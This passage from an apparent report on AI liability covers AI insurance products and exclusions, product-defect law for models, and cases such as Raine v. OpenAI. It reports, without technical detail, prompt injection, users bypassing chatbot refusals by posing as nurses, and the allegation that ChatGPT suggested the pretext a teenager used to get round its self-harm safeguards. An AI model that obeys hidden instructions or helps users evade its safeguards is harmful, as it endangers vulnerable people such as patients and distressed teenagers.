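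Munich Re's aiSure, which dates from 2018, backs a developer's guarantee to its customers that a model will perform at a certain level. If a developer promises a bank that its model will catch 95% of fraudulent payments and the measured rate falls to 90%, the developer owes the bank whatever the guarantee provides, and Munich Re covers that debt. The bank only has to show that the model missed the target, not that there was a defect, an attack or carelessness. The weakness is that the payment depends on the measured performance, so it may not match what the bank lost.

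Armilla launched a liability policy backed by the Lloyd's market in April 2025 and raised its limit to $25m in January 2026. Leung and colleagues report that Armilla advertises cover for "AI Model Error Liability" and "AI Agent Failures". The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50m for failures such as hallucination (a confident false output), intellectual property infringement and data leakage. It ties its cover to an audit of the customer's AI agent.

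| Insurer or form | Words or events that decide the matter | Closest label |
|---|---|---|
| ISO | "Arising out of" generative AI | None: the exclusion can apply to all five |
| Berkley | "Use, deployment, or development" of any AI | None: the exclusion can apply to all five |
| Coalition | "Security failure", including prompt injection | Attack |
| AXA XL | Data poisoning, usage rights, AI Act violations | Attack for poisoning; none for the rest |
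| Munich Re | Performance below a guaranteed level | Malfunction |
| Armilla | "Model error" and "agent failures" | Malfunction, sometimes defect |
| AIUC | Hallucination, infringement, data leakage | Malfunction, or breach for leakage |

The AXA XL, Munich Re, Armilla and AIUC rows rest on public descriptions, because their full policy wordings are hard to obtain.

These products do not fully replace the cover that the exclusions removed. A guarantee of a model's accuracy, for example, does not replace the injury cover a contractor loses under CG 40 47. Testudo's policy comes closer, since it covers injury and property damage from AI outputs as well as defamation and data disclosure, but at launch Testudo declined to insure firms that develop or customize AI systems. Rosanes points out that businesses could already buy separate cyber policies when ISO excluded cyber losses from general liability,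 whereas no "admitted" product (one sold under the state's ordinary insurance regulation) yet fills the AI gap.

### Counting the market's positions

Leung and colleagues tried to map the whole market. They compared 55 threats, drawn largely from security specialists' catalogues, with 26 insurance items: 14 products that cover AI by name, six traditional lines such as cyber and crime, and six sets of exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 pairs, using language models to help find sources. They settled disagreements by discussion, and when they could not agree, they chose the more cautious code.

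| Code | Meaning | Cells | Share of all cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | Public material names the threat or clearly includes it | 243 | 17.0% |
| Silent | Cover depends on disputed wording | 127 | 8.9% |
| Excluded | The wording removes the threat | 91 | 6.4% |
| No position | The product is unrelated, or evidence is lacking | 969 | 67.8% |

Of the 461 cells with a position, 52.7% are affirmative, but this figure does not measure the share of AI claims that insurers would pay. Under the coding rules, a product page that promised cover for "hallucination" was enough for an affirmative code, even if the contract contained conditions that would defeat most claims. Leung and colleagues therefore describe their affirmative count as an upper limit. They had no payment records to check it against, because Armilla and AIUC had been selling cover for less than two years and Munich Re does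 not publish losses for aiSure.

The grid also gives every product equal weight. A specialist policy with few customers fills as many cells as a form that most general liability insurers could adopt, and four products (AIUC's, Coalition's AI endorsement, Armilla's liability policy and Testudo's) supply 137 of the 243 affirmative codes. The ISO exclusions account for only three excluded cells, compared with 39 for Berkley's. Leung and colleagues coded the ISO forms narrowly and say that a literal reading of "arising out of" could exclude many more threats. The headline result therefore depends partly on the phrase that insurers and policyholders are most likely to dispute. If the ISO forms excluded as many cells as Berkley's, and the extra cells are currently coded as having no position, the excluded total would rise from 91 to 127 and the affirmative share would fall to about 49%.

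Leung and colleagues also cite a companion study that compared the 55 threats with 3,054 publicly reported incidents from 2024 to 2026. Model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes, had seven affirmative codes and no incidents. Deepfake fraud, the most frequent threat in recent incidents, had three affirmative codes. Public incident reports probably miss much of the drift, because a slow decline in accuracy rarely makes the news. Still, the mismatch is a reason not to treat the number of products on offer as a measure of protection.

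In an observation that applies directly to the hospital, Leung and colleagues note that Munich Re, Armilla and AIUC appear to present attacks on AI systems as failures of the model or agent, while cyber insurers still ask about unauthorized access. If an outsider tricks a chatbot into disclosing records, a policyholder with AI liability cover might claim for an "agent failure" without having to prove that anyone broke in. Leung and colleagues suggest that such claims could move from cyber to AI policies. They think it more likely that cyber insurance will remain the main source of payment, because it has covered new kinds of attack before and its wording fits stolen data well. Which policy pays would also affect recovery, because an insurer that has paid for a model's failure has an obvious reason to pursue the developer.

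### "Arising out of"

No court appears to have ruled on the meaning of an AI exclusion. McMullin told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that there was no leading case yet, and Lyons, writing for a December issue, still describes the disputes as being in the future. McMullin expects the first dispute to be over an errors and omissions or directors' and officers' policy. Until a court rules, the arguments rest on how judges have read the same phrase elsewhere.

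On the broad reading, a loss arises out of AI if AI was one link in the chain of events that produced it. Shumaker says the insurer need not show that AI was the only cause, and Gallagher thinks a contributing role may be enough. This reading has solid support, because courts in New York and several other states already ask, when they apply similar exclusions, whether the claim would exist but for the excluded thing. The Fifth Circuit also read "arising out of" broadly in Landry's, but there the phrase was in the grant of cover, so the broad reading helped the policyholder.

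On the narrow reading, AI must be the real source of the injury, and a claim with another sufficient cause stays covered. Policyholder Pulse relies on the rule that courts read exclusions narrowly, and cites cases that policyholders won where the injury could have happened without the excluded conduct. It adds that an exclusion cannot be so broad that it "swallows" the cover. If AI becomes part of marketing, hiring, logistics and customer service, a broad reading would leave a business paying for a policy that excludes nearly everything it does. That argument is strong for a software company whose only product is an AI system and whose errors and omissions policy contains Berkley's exclusion, but weak for a builder, whose general liability policy would still cover a claim from someone who trips over a cable.

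In an example from Gallagher, a contractor uses AI to help prepare a shop drawing, the detailed plan from which a workshop makes a part. The drawing contains an error, staff approve it, and the structure fails. Suppose the part is a balcony bracket, the installer also left out some of the bolts, and a visitor hurt in the collapse wins $2m. Suppose too that the policy includes CG 40 47 and has no professional services exclusion that would apply to the drawing.

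| What it took to bring the balcony down | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| The faulty drawing alone | Excluded | Probably excluded |
| The faulty drawing and the missing bolts together | Excluded | Probably covered |
| The missing bolts alone | Covered under a "but for" test; excluded if any contribution is enough | Covered |

In the top row, the contractor's best argument is that its staff checked the drawing and their approval was a separate human mistake. The reasoning that defeated Apache's claim would help the contractor, and the insurer would cite American Tooling.

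The $2m is in dispute in the middle row. The contractor can argue that it bought the policy to cover careless installation, and that the installation was careless. The insurer can answer that the policy also excludes losses from AI, and that the balcony would have stayed up without the AI's error. In a state with a "but for" test, the insurer has the better argument, because "arising out of" does not ordinarily mean "arising only out of". In other states, the contractor has a reasonable chance of winning.

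Even if the insurer does not owe the $2m, it may have to pay for the contractor's lawyers. If the visitor's complaint alleges careless installation, part of the suit may be covered, and an American insurer must then generally defend all of it. The visitor's lawyer may not know that anyone used AI. A lawyer who does know has a reason to leave it out, because mentioning it could let the insurer refuse to pay. The law firm Fenwick, in *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, calls this "classification risk", meaning that whether a policy pays can depend less on the technology than on how the claimant pleads the case.

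The date of an injury can matter as much as the policy's wording. General liability policies usually cover injury that happens during the policy period, even if the lawsuit comes years later, so a visitor hurt in 2025 could lead to a claim under a 2025 policy with no AI exclusion. Policyholder Pulse suggests that adding an exclusion later is itself evidence that the older policy covered AI losses. An insurer would reply that it added the clause to clarify its existing position, but it would then have to identify the words in the older policy that supported that position.

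Buyers with bargaining power can settle some of this in advance. Jones Day advises them to strike out "arising out of", or to keep cover where AI played only an incidental part or where there was a security failure. Chaucer, a Lloyd's insurer, and Armilla sell a combined arrangement called Vanguard AI. According to Zhu, it has preset rules for dividing a loss between cyber, technology and AI cover. Those rules bind only the insurers in the arrangement, so they would not settle a dispute with the contractor's general liability insurer over the balcony.

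## When is a misbehaving model a defective product?

Liability insurance pays only when the policyholder owes somebody money, so most coverage disputes depend on who is liable. For a person injured by a model, "defect" is often the most useful label, because strict product liability applies even if the injured person has no contract with the maker and, at least in principle, even if the maker was careful. A patient who took a dangerous dose on the chatbot's advice could therefore sue the developer directly. American courts generally refuse product liability claims for purely financial loss, so the hospital would have to recover its $3m from the developer under their contract.

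### The American tests

State law governs product liability, and most states recognize defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. The Restatement (Third) of Torts (1998), an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, describes a manufacturing defect as a departure from the product's intended design, such as a crack in one bottle from a production run.

A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, and this test fits language models badly. A model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the software usually picks among the likely ones at random, so the same question can produce a safe answer on one run and a dangerous one on the next. A claimant might argue that each answer is a separate unit and that the dangerous one is defective, like a cracked bottle in a batch of sound ones. The developer has the better argument,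 because every copy of the model is identical and the developer meant it to choose words at random. The claimant would have a stronger case if the developer had loaded a corrupted file or released the wrong version.

Most claims over models will therefore concern design. States use two tests for design defects. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Florida's highest court endorsed this test in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015). Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, and the Restatement (Third) requires the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the harm. California has let claimants use either test since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Claimants there who choose risk-utility need only show that the design caused the injury,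 and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers.

The consumer-expectations and risk-utility tests call for different evidence when a model's behaviour varies. A jury applying consumer expectations can look at the one answer that caused the harm. Most people know that chatbots make mistakes, which helps the developer if the chatbot gave a wrong opening time, but few would expect a hospital's chatbot to recommend a lethal dose. A jury weighing risk against utility needs to know how often the model fails and what it would cost to make it fail less often.

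Suppose the hospital's chatbot answers 1m questions about medicines a year. One answer in 50,000 is dangerous, and one dangerous answer in ten injures somebody, at an average cost of $100,000, so the expected harm is $200,000 a year. For $60,000 a year the developer could have added a second model to check the answers, which would have stopped 90% of the dangerous ones and saved $180,000. But the checker would also have blocked 5% of the sound answers, about 50,000 of them. If a sound answer is worth $1, the checker's total cost is $110,000 and the design without it looks defective. If a sound answer is worth $3, the total cost is $210,000 and the developer was right to leave the checker out. Juries do not calculate this precisely, but a claimant with a single transcript would still struggle under this test, because the developer and the hospital have the failure rates.

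A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a foreseeable danger. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" tells patients little about doses and doesn't warn them that asking the same question twice may produce two different answers. A claimant must still show that a better warning would have prevented the injury.

A claimant who cannot identify a specific defect may still be able to rely on the malfunction doctrine. The Restatement (Third) lets a jury infer a defect when the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from one and other causes do not fully explain it. A Florida appeals court took a similar approach in *Cassisi v. Maytag* (1981), where homeowners blamed their clothes dryer for a house fire. The doctrine suits AI in one respect, because often nobody can say what in a model's training led to a bad answer. Repeating the question proves little, since a model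 that errs once in 50,000 answers will almost certainly answer correctly the next time.

However, dryers do not ordinarily catch fire, whereas even the best models sometimes give wrong answers, so a developer can deny that a wrong answer implies a defect. The claimant would also have to address other possible causes, such as the hospital's own settings or hidden instructions from an outsider, and might need logs to do so.

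### Garcia v. Character Technologies

All these tests assume there is a product. American courts have generally refused to treat ideas, words or images as products, and have rejected claims that a video game or the literature of Dungeons & Dragons was defective because of what it led someone to do. Courts disagree about social media. One California judge thought Facebook was closer to a service, while another allowed product claims over how social media platforms functioned.

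The leading chatbot ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. She sued the company, its founders and Google, alleging among other things that the app was defective and lacked adequate warnings. The defendants argued that the app was a service and that the First Amendment protected its output as speech.

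In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia's complaint objected both to content (sexual conversations and remarks about suicide) and to design choices (the app did not check users' ages, did not let them exclude indecent material, and gave its characters human mannerisms). Conway reasoned that the design choices had made the harmful conversations possible. She relied partly on a Florida case in which Lyft's app had allegedly distracted a driver. The claim in that case concerned the app and not the information it displayed.

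An age check is easy to separate from what a chatbot writes, but some design choices, such as a character's nervous "Uhm", are harder to separate because they consist of words. The patient who took the wrong dose would face this difficulty, since the harm came from information in the answer. Under Conway's approach, the patient's lawyer would do better to base the claim on the missing checker than on the sentence that recommended the dose.

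Conway also said she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The free-speech group FIRE's case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls Conway's First Amendment analysis cursory and notes that defendants have no automatic right to appeal such an order immediately. The order decided only that Garcia's allegations, if true, could support her claims. Eric Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* suggests that early wins like hers may offer plaintiffs "false hope". News Radio 1450 WILM's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026) mentions a mediated settlement with the family of a teenager who died. The family is apparently Garcia's, and if so, no jury will decide in her case whether the app was defective.

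### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles whether software is a product by including it in the definition. According to DataGuidance, the preamble adds that the developer of an AI system should count as a manufacturer. The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity.

The directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, so products launched on that day would have fallen under neither the new rules nor the 1985 directive they replace. A correction in May 2026 fixed this. Models already on sale by 8 December stay under the old rules. Developers often revise a model and keep its name, so there will probably be disputes over when an update becomes a new product.

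A directive binds private companies only through national law, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass those laws. If a country misses the deadline, claimants there would normally have to rely on its existing law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows. The national laws should end up similar, because the directive generally forbids both stricter and looser rules.

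Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used professionally. The patient who took the dangerous dose could therefore claim, but the hospital could not claim its $3m. A patient whose records leaked would also gain little and would have to turn to data protection law, because disclosing data neither destroys nor corrupts it.

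That patient might be able to sue more than one defendant. A firm that puts its own name on a product and presents itself as the maker counts as a manufacturer, so a hospital that ran the chatbot under its own brand could be liable alongside the developer. A deployer could also be liable if it substantially modified the model outside the developer's control and then put it into service.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are "entitled to expect" or than the law requires. This resembles the consumer expectations test, but the article also lists circumstances that a court must consider, several of which are directly relevant to the hospital's chatbot.

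| Circumstance in Article 7 | Bearing on the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Reasonably foreseeable use | Patients will ask about doses even if the hospital meant the chatbot only for appointments |
| Ability to keep learning after launch | The developer may have to answer for behaviour that the model acquires later |
| Safety requirements, including for cybersecurity | Weak protection against hidden instructions can count as a lack of safety |
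| Needs of the intended users | Patients may be ill, frightened or very young |
| When the product left the maker's control | A court can judge a model that runs on the developer's servers by later standards |

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive provides several presumptions. A court must presume a defect if the damage came from an "obvious malfunction" during foreseeable use. A chatbot that recommends ten times the safe dose would probably count as an obvious malfunction, while one that gives slightly unsuitable advice might not. The court must also presume a defect if the defendant fails to hand over relevant evidence it has. A developer that kept no logs has less to hand over, but the claimant could use another rule, under which the court must presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect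 is likely. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

Manufacturers can escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after launch, unless it came from software or a missing safety update that was still within their control. Most developers that run their own models will therefore get little from this exemption. Manufacturers can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge, though member states may withdraw that defence. It would be weak in cases of invented facts or prompt injection, which researchers have described for years.

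The rule on third parties matters most when someone attacks the model. If a defect and another person's act together cause the damage, that person's act does not reduce the maker's liability to the injured person. Suppose an outsider's hidden instructions led a defective chatbot to recommend the dangerous dose, and the patient's damages are €500,000. The developer owes the patient the full amount and may then pursue the outsider. But the patient still has to show that the model was defective, and a successful attack doesn't prove that by itself. The patient's own fault can reduce the award, so developers will have reason to allege misuse. They cannot use a contract to limit what they owe the patient.

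### Why a defect may leave the developer uninsured

A developer facing an injury claim would normally ask its general liability insurer to pay for its lawyers, but the claimant's case can undermine that request, as the Delaware Superior Court's decision in *Hartford Casualty Insurance Co. v. Instagram, LLC* (2026) shows.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, faces about 3,400 complaints on behalf of children, about 1,700 from school districts and local governments, and suits by 43 states. The plaintiffs allege that Meta designed its platforms to be addictive and aimed them at young people. Meta's insurance policies covered bodily injury only if an accident caused it. In February 2026 Judge Sheldon Rennie, applying California law, held that the insurers had no duty to defend Meta.

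California judges ask whether a complaint alleges anything other than deliberate conduct and, if it doesn't, whether some independent and unforeseen event caused the harm. Many of the complaints against Meta alleged negligence, but Rennie relied on the facts they alleged. Meta had allegedly chosen its features to keep users engaged, and in California conduct is deliberate if the policyholder meant to do the act, even if it didn't mean to hurt anyone. He cited a case in which a woman had trees cut down on land she wrongly thought was hers. The cutting was deliberate and so not an accident, though dropping a chainsaw would have been one. Meta argued that harmful posts by other users were the unforeseen event. Rennie answered that its platforms existed to deliver such posts, and compared Meta to an opioid distributor that had blamed doctors and pharmacists for addiction.

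Under this reasoning, the stronger the design-defect case against an AI developer, the weaker the developer's claim on its insurer. To prove a design defect, a claimant usually has to identify a choice the developer made and show that the danger was foreseeable. On Rennie's reading, a choice is not an accident and a foreseeable harm is not an unforeseen event. An insurer could make the same argument about Garcia's complaint, with its allegations about human mannerisms and known risks. A manufacturing defect such as a corrupted file would be much easier to present as an accident. Failure to warn might also have preserved coverage, because Rennie thought it could support a separate negligence claim, but Meta had not distinguished it from design.

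Lawyers for policyholders have criticized the ruling. In *Meta Coverage Ruling Could Erode Broad Duty To Defend*, Malone and O'Neill (2026) object that unintended results are the core of what insurance covers, and that the ruling can make any side effect of a successful business plan look foreseeable. They think the ruling may be limited to its unusual facts. Tae Andrews, another policyholder lawyer, told Insurance Journal that Delaware's courts were "hollowing out" the duty to defend (*Meta Loses Insurance for Defense in Major Social Media Addiction Litigation*, 2026).

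The first objection has force because every maker designs its products on purpose. If deliberate design always ruled out an accident, product liability insurance would pay for little beyond manufacturing errors. The insurers' best answer is that the complaints described a company that set out to hold children's attention and succeeded, not an ordinary product with a hidden flaw. Rennie himself noted a tension in the California cases, where courts treat the policyholder's intent as irrelevant but still examine its purpose.

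Other states are more generous to policyholders. Florida's highest court held in *State Farm v. CTC Development* (1998) that an undefined "accident" includes harm the policyholder neither expected nor intended. A developer with the same policy, facing the same lawsuit, could therefore have its defence paid for in Florida but not in California.

In March 2026 a California jury held Meta and YouTube liable for millions of dollars (Salimbene and Fliegel, *Insurance Coverage Fallout in the Wake of Social Media Addiction Ruling*, 2026). Meta then argued to Rennie that a verdict of negligence showed its conduct could have been accidental. Rennie replied, in the Delaware Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendants Meta Platforms, Inc. and Instagram LLC's Motion for Reargument* (2026), that a company can be negligent without having an accident in the insurance sense, and that the duty to defend depends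 on the allegations and on what insurers knew when Meta asked for help, not on what a jury later finds. Meta appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court in June. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Appeals Social Media Addiction Liability Insurance Ruling* (2026) puts the possible cost of such suits to social media companies at up to $400bn.

### When the developer cannot pay

Meta can afford its own lawyers, but many developers could not pay for a long defence, let alone a large judgment. Character Technologies, the company that Garcia sued, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026).

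Lawsuits were only part of Character.AI's trouble. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing 404 Media, reports that the company spent $56.1m on computing in the first eight months of 2026 and was still losing $8m to $9m a month in August. Its monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3m.

According to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, Character.AI had more than $50m in debt. Disney's opening offer was $20m, which CBS News describes as the price of a licence to the company's intellectual property. If an auction of the company's assets raised $32m, with no other money available and all creditors ranked equally, creditors owed $50m would collect 64 cents on the dollar. Another $50m in injury awards would cut that to 32 cents. Injured people would probably get less, because secured lenders and bankruptcy costs are normally paid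 first. Bot Mutiny found nothing in the filings it reviewed about how the company would treat the lawsuits.

Insurance matters most to victims when the developer is bankrupt, since a liability policy usually still covers claims against it. A ruling like Rennie's would remove that source of money just as the developer's own ran out. The European directive allows member states to compensate victims when the defendant is insolvent, preferably without public money, but does not require them to.

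A victim's best protection may be a second defendant that can afford to pay. Garcia alleged that Google had agreed in August 2024 to a $2.7bn deal to license Character.AI's model and had rehired the company's founders. Google replied that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Unlike Character.AI, however, Google could have paid a judgment in full.

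## When does misuse shift the cost to the user?

A developer that can afford to pay a judgment has a strong reason to blame the user for the harm. Its lawyers will usually call the user's conduct misuse, which can mean at least three things. The user may have broken the terms of service, deliberately bypassed a safeguard, or used the system in a way that its rules forbid but its design encourages. Judges and juries are likely to treat these differently, and the two sides in the best-known chatbot case disagree about which kind occurred.

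### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a California high school student, began using OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. That August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. They allege that ChatGPT became Adam's closest confidant, drew him away from his family and gave him information about methods of suicide.

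The *First Amended Complaint*, which the family's lawyers at Edelson PC filed in October 2025, makes seven claims. Four allege defective design or missing warnings, under strict liability and negligence. The lawyers write that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed", and they trace the harm to two changes in OpenAI's instructions to its models. ChatGPT originally refused outright to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly replaced that refusal with an instruction to let users "feel heard and understood" and never to quit the conversation. In February 2025, it allegedly took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and instructed the model to "take extra care in risky situations".

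The lawyers say that Adam's use then grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. The timing is consistent with their claim but doesn't prove that the change caused the increase, since a teenager in growing distress might have written more anyway.

In its answer of 25 November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It argued that, if anything could count as a cause, Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" had "caused or contributed to" the harm "in whole or in part", as Futurism quotes the filing. According to Carrier Management (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also said he had told the chatbot about having suicidal thoughts years before he used it, and about cries for help that people around him had ignored.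 The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* also reports the company's claim that he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings.

OpenAI relied on terms of use that require parental consent for users under 18 and prohibit both using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm and bypassing its protective measures (EMARKETER, *OpenAI defends ChatGPT amid lawsuits over mental health harms*). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was accusing Adam of breaking its terms by using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (quoted in Cuthbertson (2025), *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager’s suicide, claiming he violated terms and conditions*).

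No jury has yet heard the case. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over. By December, Judge Ethan Schulman of the San Francisco Superior Court had 33 suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, and if Schulman agrees, the strict liability claims would fail before the court considered misuse.

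### What the misuse defence requires

Product makers have long argued that a customer's misuse, not a defect, caused an injury. This argument is weaker when the maker could have foreseen the misuse. Screwdrivers aren't meant for opening paint tins, but their makers know that people use them that way, so they have to consider what happens if the blade snaps. In *LeBouef v. Goodyear* (1980), the Fifth Circuit, applying Louisiana law, held Ford liable for a crash in which a drunk driver drove his car at over 100 miles an hour on tyres that were unsafe above 85. The driver was breaking the law, but Ford had marketed the car for its performance and could expect some buyers to drive it that fast.

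In California, misuse is a complete defence only if the maker proves that the use was "so highly extraordinary" that it could not reasonably have foreseen it, and that the misuse was the sole cause of the harm. Of the five terms in OpenAI's answer, only "unforeseeable use" matches that test. "Unauthorized use" is a contractual idea, and in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963) California's highest court refused to let makers define the scope of their liability for defective products by contract. Defence lawyers in California generally have to raise such defences in their answer or risk losing them, though the list may look heavy-handed when the user was a child who died.

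OpenAI's terms are awkward evidence for this defence, because a company that forbids its customers to use a chatbot for self-harm has plainly thought of the possibility. The 100 referrals create the same problem, because each suggests the system had recognized the danger. OpenAI can reply that the ban and the referrals show how seriously it took a risk that no developer can eliminate. That reasonably answers the charge of carelessness, but it does little to show that the use was unforeseeable.

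The words "in part" in OpenAI's answer suggest a more modest defence, comparative fault. The jury assigns each responsible party a percentage of the fault, and the award falls by the injured person's percentage. California's highest court extended this rule to strict product liability in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), in which a driver was thrown from his car after a door latch failed. In California, a claimant who is 60% at fault for a $1m loss still collects $400,000, while in Florida a claimant who is more than 50% at fault generally collects nothing. A jury would normally judge a 16-year-old against other children of the same age and experience, so his share should be smaller than an adult's.

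Suicide complicates causation. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court held that a suicide the person had the power to resist breaks the chain of causation if the defendant was merely negligent, but not if the defendant meant to cause serious distress. TIME (2025) reports that the October amendment moved the Raines' case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could also raise the damages. But the family may find it much harder to prove that OpenAI intended distress than that it deliberately loosened a safeguard. The amendment could also make it harder to collect from OpenAI's insurers, since California law bars insurers from paying for a policyholder's wilful acts.

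### Terms, safeguards and invitations

Suppose the hospital's terms limit use of its chatbot to booking appointments. A patient takes a dangerous dose that the chatbot suggested and suffers a $1m injury. The percentages in the table are guesses at what a jury might decide in a state like California.

| Kind of misuse | What the patient did | Patient's share of fault | Patient bears |
|---|---|---|---|
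| Breaking the terms | Asked about a dose, without having read the terms | 10% | $100,000 |
| Getting past a safeguard | Met a refusal, then pretended to be a nurse | 40% | $400,000 |
| Invited use | Pressed a button marked "Ask about your medicines" | 0% | $0 |

All three patients broke the same rule, but only the one who pretended to be a nurse knew the chatbot was not supposed to answer. Even that patient would probably not bear the whole cost, because people often lie to chatbots and a developer can test for it.

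Developers have a good argument for shifting the cost of misuse to users. The model cannot see who is typing, and nurses need to know about doses. If developers had to pay whenever somebody lied successfully, they would make the model refuse nurses too. Outright refusals can also do harm in conversations about suicide, since a person who reaches out and gets a stock reply may not try again. Users control what they ask and what they do with the answer, and most people who talk to ChatGPT about their troubles come to no harm.

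The family can answer that a safeguard against self-harm exists for people in distress, some of whom will try to get around it. The developer, unlike the user, can strengthen the safeguard and see how often it fails. A developer can forbid every dangerous use in its terms at almost no cost. If that were enough to shift the loss to the user, the developer would have much less reason to build safeguards that work.

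Adam's conduct seems to fit all three rows. OpenAI says he broke its terms and got past the safeguards, while his parents say he used ChatGPT as its design encouraged him to. Kashmir Hill of the New York Times reported in August 2025 that ChatGPT had suggested the pretext Adam used to get round its refusals. If a jury accepts that, the bypass looks much more like an invited use. OpenAI acknowledged the same month that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general, in complaints filed against the company on 14 October 2026, pointed out that some guardrails are easy to circumvent.

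On the public evidence, misuse looks weak as a complete defence in Raine but more plausible as a reason to reduce the award. OpenAI's separate argument that Adam's illness, not ChatGPT, caused his death may matter more because it doesn't depend on whether he broke any rule.

Blaming the user can also shift the cost to someone the user hurts. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a suit by a woman who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. She did not misuse anything, so she has no fault that would reduce her damages. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. If a jury put most of the fault on the gunman, she would probably collect little of his share of the damages.

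### Foreseeable misuse in European law

The EU's AI Act (2024) addresses the same problem before anyone is hurt. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. The provider of a "high-risk" system, meaning whoever develops it or markets it under their own name, must assess the risks of such misuse and take measures against them. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and sorting emergency patients. A general-purpose chatbot is not ordinarily on the list, so this duty would not have applied in a case like Adam's.

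The Act can also move responsibility to the deployer. If the hospital used a general chatbot to decide which emergency patients to treat first, a purpose its developer had not intended, the hospital would become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the provider's duties.

Authorities enforce the Act mainly through fines, and it does not compensate victims. It may still help them claim compensation under the new product liability directive, which presumes a defect when a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. The directive's preamble also counts misuse as foreseeable use when it is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", and gives the behaviour of children as an example. A developer that made OpenAI's argument about a 16-year-old in a European court would have to counter that passage.

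### Copyright indemnities

The same label appears in businesses' contracts with AI vendors. Someone who publishes a model's output can infringe copyright without knowing it, so the large vendors promise to defend paying customers and cover what they have to pay. Certain conduct by the customer cancels this promise, which is called an indemnity. Vendors often revise these terms, and the table describes versions published up to 2025.

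| Vendor | Customers it protects | Conduct that can cancel the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Users of its paid Copilot products and of OpenAI models on its cloud | Switching off or evading filters; on the cloud, leaving out required safeguards |
| OpenAI | Businesses and software developers | Disabling, ignoring or not using filters and citation features; modifying the output or combining it with other products |
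| Google | Users of listed cloud and office AI services | Disregarding or switching off filters and source citations; continuing after notice of a claim |

All three also exclude customers who had no right to use the material they entered, or who knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe. These exclusions are easy to defend because an indemnity without them would encourage deliberate copying. A customer who turns off a filter for copied text has likewise accepted a risk that the vendor offered to reduce.

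OpenAI's wording goes further. A marketing agency that asks for a draft, edits it and lays it out in another company's design program has both modified the output and combined it with another product. Read literally, the clause withdraws the agency's protection, even though drafts are meant to be used this way. The agency would argue that the clause applies only when its own changes caused the infringement, and a court might well agree, but the clause isn't plainly limited to that case.

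Suppose the draft contained a passage from a guidebook, the publisher won $800,000, and the agency had never turned on an optional feature that would have flagged the passage. A jury might have assigned the agency 20% of the fault, or $160,000. Under an indemnity that requires the agency to use such features, it could have to pay the full $800,000, because failing to meet that condition usually removes all of the protection. Vendors also decide which features exist and whether they are on by default, so an agency that wants to stay protected has to follow changes to the product as well as the contract.

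Business contracts also commonly require the customer to cover claims against the developer that arise from use outside the rules. If the hospital connected its chatbot to patient records against the developer's terms, it could have to bear its own $3m and also reimburse the developer for the cost of the patients' lawsuits. The patients could still sue the developer, since they never signed the contract.

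## What do existing AI incident taxonomies record?

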